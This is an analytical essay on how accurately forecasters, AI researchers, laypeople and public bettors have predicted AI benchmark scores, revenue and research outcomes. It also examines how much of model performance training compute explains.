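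Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*, compared the forecasts with the results. The best score on MATH had risen to 69.6 per cent, which was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th, so both were close to the middle of what he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, which anyone can join, had made very similar forecasts, which he judged slightly better than his own. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly on MMLU, even though they had an extra month. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5 per cent, but GPT-4 later scored 86.4 per cent. Steinhardt had said at the time that their median looked too low, because combining two existing models should give about 74 per cent.

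He could not score the tournament's forecasts directly because they were for 2024, so he used Metaculus's latest forecast to estimate how likely the results were to exceed the top of each group's range. Metaculus gave a 50 per cent chance that the MMLU score would be higher than the superforecasters' 95th percentile, a level they thought it had only a 5 per cent chance of passing. It gave a 30 per cent chance that the score would be higher than the AI experts' 95th percentile. He ranked Metaculus and himself about equal, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The ranking covers only two benchmarks, relies partly on a forecast in place of results, and includes his own forecasts. But the tournament's results later showed that the experts had been more accurate than the superforecasters on both benchmarks, as he had expected.

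In July 2022, a model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7 to 50 per cent. First-round forecasts in the tournament were due at about that time, and the superforecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that the score would exceed 55 per cent by 2024. They seem to have missed the news or run out of time to use it, and their final-round forecasts were much higher. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better in the first round only because they had heard about Minerva in time. Forecasters did not need to understand how Minerva works to see that, with the score already at 50 per cent, 55 was a low ceiling for 2024.

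Forecasting practice also mattered. Steinhardt and the AI experts had almost the same median forecast for MATH in 2024, about 80 per cent, but his 95th percentile was 97.5 per cent and theirs was 95, so he left more room for surprise. He credits this to having practised calibration. His technical reasoning was also fairly good. He had written down in advance which improvements would raise the scores, and most of them happened, although he forgot that future models would train on more data as well as being larger. Together, his calibration and technical reasoning made him about as accurate as the Metaculus crowd.

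Some of Hypermind's errors may have come from its website. One reader who had taken part in both contests thought Hypermind's traders were less informed, but also recalled that an earlier version of the site had limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. The site also displayed the current score, which might have drawn uninformed forecasters' predictions towards that number.

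### People who follow AI closely

If paying attention to AI makes people better forecasters, those who follow AI news should forecast AI progress well. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest recruited 421 people for a forecasting survey, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

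| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

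These are good forecasts, especially for FrontierMath, where the score rose twentyfold. They are a little less impressive than the table suggests, because OpenAI announced its o3 model at about the time of the survey. That model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24 per cent and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7 per cent, and the organisers later updated the reference scores that respondents saw. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some respondents had not continued the existing trend and others thought laboratories would be reluctant to publish high scores.

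The group did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the top of the growth range many had in mind, would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its assessment of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. They also expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

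The AI Digest survey bears on whether the experts in the 2022 tournament were well informed or just optimistic. Half of its respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. These respondents tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate, which suggests that optimism alone does not produce good AI forecasts.

The survey is much weaker evidence about technical training. About 73 per cent of respondents claimed professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less, and Epoch AI does not report how well the other 27 per cent did. Respondents also chose to take part, and forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting two or three.

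### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a much larger exercise called LEAP, in which 339 experts have answered monthly surveys since June 2025 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The institute chose the kind of people policymakers would consult, namely highly cited machine-learning scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The respondents to the second survey were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists, 97 researchers at think tanks, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons.

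LEAP's "experts" therefore include many people who would count here as non-experts, so it is especially useful that Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and expected slightly less progress where they did not. The public expected less progress than the experts on most questions. For example, the median forecast for AI's score on FrontierMath by 2030 was 75 per cent among experts and 50 per cent among the public.

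The Forecasting Research Institute does not seem to have published a comparison of the LEAP groups' accuracy yet, and many of the questions run to 2030 or 2040. Two posts give partial results. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers a survey from late 2025. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares the forecasts of superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and Todd himself with what had happened by October 2026. Todd has written about AI timelines and joined the panel in August 2025.

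| Question | Forecasts from the panel | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Experts 75% and public 50% by 2030 | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming | Experts 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 23% by end of 2026 | 33% or 53% (see below) |
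| Longest tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time, as measured by METR | Most expected 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised AI revenue | Superforecasters $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by end of 2026 | $225 billion for frontier AI companies by end of 2026 | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro, while Todd says AI reached 53 per cent by the end of 2025. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems in the test set. Solving eight would give 53 per cent, so both figures could be right if another model, or a later attempt, solved that many. Neither Todd nor the institute confirms this.

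Both figures are well above the experts' forecast of 14 per cent for 2026, and the lower one matches their forecast for the end of 2030. But the set has only 15 problems, so each is worth almost 7 percentage points, and the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. The same reader noted that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. On that count, GPT-5.2 raised the number of problems that at least one model could solve by only two.

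### How far to trust Todd's scorecard

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI researchers did better but still expected progress to be too slow. In his view, only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd chose which forecasts to include and scored his own along with everyone else's, though he judges his own fairly harshly. He counts three of his panel forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow, and calls one of his predictions about mathematics "woefully off". Some of his earlier numbers, from a March 2025 article, were not formal forecasts, so his verdict that about three were on track depends on how he interprets them.

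A bigger problem is that Todd published his comparison in October 2026, before several of the forecasts had reached their deadlines at the end of 2026 or in 2030. Because benchmark records can only rise, a forecast that was too low can be proved wrong years early, but one that was too high can't be proved wrong until its deadline. For example, Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion looks too high, but he can still count it as within his range until December. Any comparison made before the deadlines will therefore tend to show that people were too cautious. The forecasts that have already failed are still wrong, but nobody yet knows how many equally bold ones will turn out to be too high.

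Forecasters did not underestimate everything. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. Most expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 per cent, a much smaller miss than those on FrontierMath. But even AI 2027, a scenario of unusually fast progress, set its revenue figure for September 2026 too low.

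Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes, neither of which was really about machine learning. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Steady progress that takes a score from 2 to 4 per cent would later take it from 10 to 20 per cent in a similar step, but he had expected something closer to 10 to 12. He says his forecasts had improved by the end of 2025, once he had corrected both mistakes.

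The AI Digest respondents had avoided the same mistake. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent at the end of 2026. More than half a year earlier, the respondents had forecast 40 per cent for the end of 2025, and they were almost exactly right.

### Unsolved mathematics

Machine-learning researchers may have made the largest error of all. In December 2024, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at the field's top conferences. According to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for solving these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one.

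In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an AI system had solved one of them, the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Nobody has yet formally validated the proof, and Todd says this could take several years, so the survey's forecast is not yet wrong on this point. By October, OpenAI also claimed that its AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds up, the solution will have come 28 years before the researchers' median date of 2054. That median leaves some chance of a much earlier solution, but very few people seem to have thought one likely. Todd himself had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

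The researchers' date had moved later even though AI was getting better at mathematics. In the previous AI Impacts survey, from 2023, they put the same milestone 27 years ahead, which would have been 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years*. Their general forecasts have moved in the other direction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that the median date for machines to outperform people at every task became 13 years earlier in a single year. Dates that move this much between surveys cannot be precise, whether they come from experts or non-experts.

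LEAP's experts came closer on mathematics, though their question was easier. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. About a quarter of the experts put the chance below 30 per cent.

### Who erred least, and why

The most accurate forecasters on benchmark questions were the AI Digest respondents, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt, who all followed AI closely and made careful numerical forecasts. The domain experts in the 2022 tournament came next, followed by the superforecasters. The public probably came last. LEAP's public sample gave a lower forecast for FrontierMath than its experts did, and the tournament's public sample was much less accurate across all subjects. This ranking combines contests with different questions and deadlines, so only the order within each contest is at all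 reliable.

Nearly everyone underestimated benchmark scores and revenue. The main exceptions are SWE-bench Verified and, outside the benchmarks, public concern about AI. Superforecasters' caution helped them more on slow-moving subjects such as hydrogen and carbon capture, which is why their overall record was as good as the experts'. A civil servant reading a superforecaster's estimate of next year's benchmark scores should probably shift it upwards, but has much less reason to do so for an estimate of AI's effect on employment.

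Attention to AI seems to explain more of the gap than technical training does. In LEAP, economists and computer scientists made similar forecasts and so made similar mistakes. Conference authors, who have more technical training than any other group here, predicted that AI would solve unsolved mathematics problems at a date that already looks decades too late. Superforecasters missed a change in the MATH score that anyone could have read about. Steinhardt noticed that experts were much less accurate in casual conversation than when they made formal predictions for a small reward. So effort matters too, though he adds that the experts who volunteer forecasts may also be better forecasters.

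Technical knowledge may still have helped indirectly, because researchers hear about new results sooner and can better tell whether a surprising score is genuine. A fair test would compare three groups of superforecasters: one given a monthly list of the latest scores and their growth rates, one given a course in machine learning, and one given neither. Until someone runs such a test, it is reasonable to think that following recent results matters more than technical training, but the evidence is circumstantial.

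These benchmark and revenue questions all concern the pace of the field. None of the contests included a question like the civil servant's, which is whether one laboratory's new training method will work.

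## Can anyone tell in advance which technical approach will work?

A civil servant who cannot follow machine-learning papers is at a disadvantage only if people who can are better at predicting which methods will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' predictions in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* by showing them descriptions of two competing ideas and asking which had done better in experiments.

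### Experts against a coin

The ideas came from recent papers at leading AI conferences. A pair might be two ways of jailbreaking a chatbot (tricking it into breaking its safety rules). A language model found the methods that each paper compared and summarised them without the results. Wen and colleagues only paired methods from the same paper, because different papers often test under different conditions. They counted the method that did better on more benchmarks as the winner, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Sixteen students then checked the pairs against the papers, which left 1,585 pairs for testing.

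Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that works with text, judged 45 of these pairs. Five researchers judged each pair and spent about nine minutes on it, and 68 per cent of them had published on the topic they were judging. Their majority vote picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9 per cent), about as often as random guessing would.

Counting only the best researcher on each topic raises the figure to 60 per cent, but Wen and colleagues could identify those people only after seeing the scores. If five people guessed the outcomes of nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would average about 69 per cent. The researchers also shared little intuition. Each agreed with their group's majority 75 per cent of the time, while coin-tossers in groups of five would do so 69 per cent of the time.

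The test used only 45 pairs, so the researchers' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 63 per cent, and they may have a modest skill that the test missed. The task was also hard because somebody had thought each idea worth publishing, so few were hopeless. Experts may be much better at rejecting hopeless ideas. A laboratory can also run a small experiment before judging an idea, rather than relying on a summary, and its researchers will understand the results better than the civil servant would.

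A language model trained for the task did better. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a tool for searching older papers and trained it further on 6,000 earlier pairs. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right (64.4 per cent), and 77 per cent of the full test set of 1,585 pairs. Its lead of seven pairs over the researchers is small, but the result on the full set is solid. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent. An answer counted only if the model repeated it when the two ideas swapped places. Past papers therefore contain some information about which ideas will work better, and the researchers do not seem to have used it.

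The system's accuracy barely changed on pairs where the older idea had won, which suggests it wasn't just picking the newer idea, even though papers tend to report that their own new method wins. It also stayed accurate when Wen and colleagues attached names such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to the losing ideas. The human experts were more easily misled. They often picked a losing idea because it involved more complicated mathematics, and a civil servant would probably make the same mistake.

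Wen and colleagues admit they cannot rule out other shortcuts. Their cleanest test used 33 pairs, each comparing an unpublished idea with an existing method. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each unpublished idea. The system got 21 pairs right. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models with similar training match or beat the most capable general-purpose models at comparing ideas. The study covers only NLP and uses data from public leaderboards, which may contain errors. Nobody has yet shown that such predictions help researchers choose what to work on.

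These studies suggest that one NLP researcher's confident opinion, formed after ten minutes with a summary, should hardly change the civil servant's forecast. They do not answer her question, because a method can beat its rival on three benchmarks and still be far from able to run a chemistry project.

### What laypeople can see in psychology

Laypeople have done slightly better than chance at a related task, predicting whether findings held up when other scientists repeated the studies. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a psychology PhD about 27 well-known findings. They were right 59 per cent of the time, and 67 per cent when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

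If the judges' errors were equally common in both directions, these accuracies would give likelihood ratios of about 1.4 and 2. A civil servant who started at 30 per cent would move to 38 per cent after a favourable lay verdict, or to 47 per cent if the judges also knew the strength of the evidence. Without that information, the verdict is about as informative as funding was in the earlier example, where investors backed 60 per cent of the failures.

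There is good reason to doubt that this would work for machine learning. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* reports that researchers concluded counterintuitive findings were the least likely to replicate. Laypeople can recognise a counterintuitive claim about human behaviour because they have spent their lives around people, but they have no comparable experience of what happens when a laboratory changes a model's reward signal.

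The participants also had expert help. Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Can laypeople predict the replicability of social science studies without expert intervention* that laypeople had beaten chance when experts turned the studies into short, accessible descriptions. The civil servant is more likely to read a press release from the laboratory seeking her funding.

The extra 8 points from knowing the strength of the evidence may be more useful to her. She could ask how many separate groups have reproduced the laboratory's result, and whether the method still does better when the rival method gets the same compute. An expert would have to help her interpret the answers, but that is easier than predicting whether the method will work.

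### A bet on foxes and lipstick

In June 2022, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image models would learn to put a scene together correctly within three years. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) recalls that he expected a slightly better language model to solve most of these problems, probably within a few months. Vitor thought the failures showed that the systems had no internal model of the world, and he thought truly fixing these problems might require solving AI as a whole.

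They agreed on five prompts, including the fox and "a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert". Alexander would win if the best image model on 1 June 2025 got every detail right for at least three of the five prompts, with ten attempts at each.

In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), Alexander argued that Google's Imagen had already drawn three of the scenes correctly. Many readers disagreed, so the data-labelling company Surge AI asked its staff to grade the pictures. They accepted only one. In the others, the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and the red basketball was too orange. He then withdrew the claim.

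Forecasters then made the same mistake. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters gave a 90 per cent chance that a model would satisfy Edwin Chen, the head of Surge, in 2023, but no model did. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen found that DALL-E 3 got two of the five scenes right, but he was still confident that a model would win by 2025. After the bet had ended, Alexander gave Google's Imagen 3 three out of five for pictures from December 2024, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four. On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right on the first try, and the writer Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed that Alexander had won.

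Alexander was right about the result, but the improvement took years instead of the few months he had first expected. His win is evidence about the pace of the field, but it doesn't show that a better language model solved the problem, because the bet allowed any image model, whatever its method. Marcus (2025), in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander won on the specifics but disputes the suggestion that AI has mastered composition in general. Alexander himself reports that 4o failed a harder prompt involving a fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven with a key.

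### A bet on economics exams

In January 2023, after ChatGPT scored a D on his labour economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan made a $500 bet with Matthew Barnett, who researched AI trends at Epoch AI. Barnett bet that by 30 January 2029 an AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms. The AI would have one attempt at each, and Caplan would grade it like a student. Caplan reasoned in *AI Bet!* that at least 95 per cent of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and he doubted that AI would be an exception.

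Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had almost failed. It scored 73 out of 100, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he had expected a C that year and a B in three years, and that "Base rates have clearly failed me." He did not concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 per cent chance of winning through luck. According to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, GPT-4 then scored 74 out of 90, another A, on an exam from autumn 2023 whose questions it was much less likely to have seen in training. In early 2025, forecasters on the prediction site Manifold gave Caplan a 7 per cent chance of winning, but the bet remains open until 2029.

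Caplan's mistake was largely his choice of reference class. He was betting on exam marks, so AI systems' marks on other exams were a much closer comparison than new technologies in general, most of which may disappoint. One reader of his original post also pointed out that someone who always predicts disappointment will be right at least 95 per cent of the time, but will miss every transformative technology until it is obvious.

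Specialists have lost similar bets. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who also studied AI trends, bet on slower progress. On the Manifold page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them says that his timelines were too long and that extending past trends would have shown that the pair were likely to lose. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet in 2025 that AI would not soon write a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal. He had conceded by August 2026, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

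These are only a few memorable bets, some of them famous because one side lost so quickly, so they are weak evidence that laypeople forecast well. But they show that a layperson can win by expecting recent improvement to continue, without knowing what will cause it.

### A scenario written in 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo's record is more impressive because he made many detailed predictions at once, including some about methods. He had trained in philosophy, not machine learning. He wrote *What 2026 looks like* in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He imagined 2022 as realistically as he could, then imagined 2023 assuming his version of 2022 had happened, and continued this way to 2026.

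Collier (2026) went through the results of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Spicer (2025) had already graded the first three years in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far*. The table combines some of their findings.

| Year in the scenario | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Revenue covers training costs within a year or so | Right |
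| 2024 | The largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Close: a reader of Spicer's post put xAI's Grok-2 at 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 | The United States restricts chip exports to China | Right, but it started in 2022 |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases as new factories open | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| 2024 | Excitement about AI fades and chatbot growth slows | Wrong |
| 2025 | Developers care less about bigger models and more about letting them work for longer, in teams | Largely right |
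| 2025 | AI matches human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy | Early: Meta's Cicero did well in 2022, against people who did not know it was an AI |
| 2026 | AI assistants become useful for serious work | Right |
| By 2026 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet into ideological territories | Mostly wrong |

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked himself what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text could become a chatbot, then a chatbot that writes notes to itself, and then a group of models that check one another's work. He predicted this sequence of capabilities correctly, but not the training method. He thought developers would produce capable assistants by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, whereas they mainly used mathematics, coding and web research.

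Spicer counted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. Spicer spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition, and some of his verdicts could easily have been different. For example, he thought the prediction that nobody would train a substantially bigger model in 2024 was one of the most impressive, but Collier counted it as a miss.

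People also talk about this scenario because it turned out well. If 200 people had written one, each with a 2 per cent chance of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 98 per cent. If only ten people had, the chance would be 18 per cent. Ten seems closer to the truth, because few people published anything so detailed. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a more accurate scenario of their own from 2021, with as much detail. He admits that he got lucky with some of the exact years.

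*Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post in which Alexander presented Kokotajlo's next scenario, claims of the earlier one that "he got it all right" before listing several misses. The earlier scenario stopped before 2027, and Kokotajlo later revealed that his unfinished draft for that year had AI taking over the world. Even if the published part has mostly come true, the most extreme prediction is not due yet.

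His success doesn't clearly show that people can forecast AI progress without technical knowledge. He had no career in machine learning, but he followed the field closely and took his estimates of falling training costs largely from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, with some adjustments. Spicer found that his specific technical claims were generally more accurate than his claims about society, although he might have been expected to need less help with the latter.

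### Can language models reach human-level intelligence?

Experts disagree about approaches even after seeing the same results. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that large language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is mathematical. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with this probability:

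P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of staying correct, and one of 1,000 tokens has almost none. The calculation is right, but its assumptions are doubtful, because a model can notice and fix a mistake in its working or run a program to check the answer. Contrary to the formula, models now often do better on hard problems when they write more before answering.

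LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that everyone knows an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. He thought nobody writes this down, so even a vastly more powerful language model would never learn it. He was badly wrong, as later chatbots answered the question easily, though a model that can describe a moving table may still be unable to control a robot that pushes one. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict how the world changes, mostly from video and other sensory data, and then use those predictions to plan.

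The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects for a different reason. He argues that language models have no stable grasp of what concepts mean, so they reason unreliably and invent facts, and that more data will not fix this. Alexander replies that shallow and deep pattern-matching differ only in degree, and that people call it "real understanding" once it is deep enough. In his retrospective on the bet, Alexander notes that after GPT-2 could not add two and one, Marcus declared in 2020 that scaling had failed. Later models handled such examples easily.

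Marcus can reasonably answer that laboratories added reinforcement learning, search and tools for running code as well as scaling up GPT-2. If one of these hybrid systems solves a problem, an optimist can credit the language model while Marcus credits the additions. Both sides have made predictions that an outsider can check, but the deadlines for many have not passed.

| Source | Prediction | Position in October 2026 |
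|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | Language models will never learn from text that an object moves with its table | Wrong |
| Marcus, 2022 | Training on more data will not by itself solve false statements and poor reasoning | Both problems have shrunk but persist; the added methods make the claim hard to test |
| Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | AGI by about now | Too optimistic, according to Kokotajlo in early 2026 |
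| Metaculus forecasters | 90 per cent chance that transformers, the design behind most language models, still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 | Due in three months |
| Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher | Opposite sides of a bet on what AI can do by the end of 2027, including writing a book of Pulitzer quality | Open |
| LeCun, 2025 | Within three to five years, nobody sensible will build AI systems around today's kind of language model | Open until 2028 to 2030 |

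So far, the critics' least accurate predictions have been that language models would never manage a particular task. Their broader claim, that scaling alone is not enough, has held up better, partly because no laboratory has relied on scaling alone. Higher scores cannot settle the argument unless someone works out how much of the improvement came from larger training runs.

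## How much of a model's capability does computing power explain?

Language models improve fairly predictably as developers use more training compute. Researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law, which in its simplest form is:

error = k × C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, and researchers estimate the constants k and b from models they have already trained. The error measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. Each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the error by 10^(−b), which is about 0.79 if b is 0.1. An error of 1 would then fall to 0.79 with ten times the compute, 0.63 with a hundred times and 0.50 with a thousand times. Halving it again would take another thousandfold increase in compute.

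Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, cite a fuller version from 2022, which can be written as:

error = F + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of tokens in its training data, and A, B, α and β are constants. F is the error that would remain however large N and D became. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so a developer can use extra compute to train a bigger model or to train on more data. Using it all for one doesn't reduce the error term for the other.

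A model's average error can fall without the model getting better at chemistry, because the average covers every token and the improvement may be in predicting legal boilerplate. Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps, and errors compound as in LeCun's formula. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 80 to 95 per cent would raise its success rate on a 20-step task from about 1 to 36 per cent, so steady improvement can look like a sudden new ability.

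Exam scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, so researchers often work with the odds of a correct answer instead of the percentage. In the data that Mertens and colleagues studied, ten times the compute multiplied those odds by about 2.2. That would raise a score from 2 per cent to 4, from 10 to 20, from 50 to 69, or from 90 to 95. Benjamin Todd's FrontierMath forecasts were too low partly because he overlooked this pattern.

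### What 809 models show

Mertens and colleagues collected scores and training compute for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and adjusted the scores for guessing. They then fitted this equation:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The period term is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it captures better methods that spread across the field. The developer term captures one company's lasting advantages, such as better data or engineering, which are the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder covers whatever is specific to a single model.

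The effects of compute and developer overlap, because companies with many chips often have good engineers too. Mertens and colleagues estimated each factor's share with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the equation in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Suppose compute alone explains 40 per cent of the variation in scores, the developer alone explains 25 per cent, and both together explain 50 per cent. Compute contributes 40 points if it is added first and 25 if it is added second, so its share is 32.5 points. The developer contributes 25 points if added first and 10 if added second, so its share is 17.5 points.

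Across all 809 models, training compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in scores, the developer about 14 per cent and shared progress about 7 per cent. The remaining 47 per cent was specific to individual models. Among models from ten major developers, compute explained 45 per cent. Knowing only a model's training compute therefore helps in predicting its score, but most of the variation has other sources.

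Models differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. By late 2024, a developer could match an early 2023 score with 7.5 times less compute by using methods that had spread across the field. Small developers needed 61 times as much compute as the most efficient developers to get the same result. Even within one company, after allowing for release dates, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Errors in the compute figures may account for some of this spread. Some of the efficiency may also come from training small models on larger models' output, since the small models' compute figures leave out the compute used to train the larger ones.

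### What the 80 to 90 per cent describes

The study's best-known result, as its abstract puts it, is that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier. This sounds like an explanation of why one leading laboratory beats another. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a news item from the group behind the study, instead describes the figure as the share of frontier "performance" that scale explains.

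Mertens and colleagues divided the scores of two models into parts due to compute, shared progress, the developer and the model itself. The models were Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best in the study's first period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in its last. Compute accounted for 77 per cent of Llama's score and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's. Each percentage is a share of one model's score and does not compare rival models.

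They also analysed the improvement between the two models separately. The best score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Growth in compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer 0.3, while the model's own term subtracted 1.3. Compute could therefore account for more than the whole improvement, because GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model, which offset part of the gain from compute.

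| What needs explaining | Share that compute explains |
|---|---|
| The score of the best model in its period | 77% for Llama 2 70B, 88% for GPT-4.5 |
| The rise in the best score between those two models | More than 100% |
| Differences among all 809 models | 32% |
| Differences among models from ten major developers | 45% |
| The gap between two leading laboratories in the same month | No estimate |

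The civil servant needs the last row to judge whether her laboratory will beat its rival, but it is easy to fill in with the wrong number. Compute can explain nearly all of the growth in capability over time but very little of the gap between rivals. This is because the best models' compute grew about 5,000-fold over the period, according to Mertens and colleagues, while rivals in any one month may have similar amounts.

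If two laboratories' models would each score 80 per cent with equal compute, and one laboratory doubles its compute, the equation predicts that its model's score would rise to about 84 per cent. A 41-fold improvement in efficiency, the gap between one company's good and bad models, would raise the score to about 93 per cent. Extra compute had an even weaker effect in the half of the major developers' models that used the most compute. In that group, a tenfold increase multiplied the odds by only 1.6, so doubling compute would add about 2 points. This estimate comes from just 61 models, but they are the closest match to a race between rich laboratories.

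### A better model from less compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) describes the main counter-example, GPT-5. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

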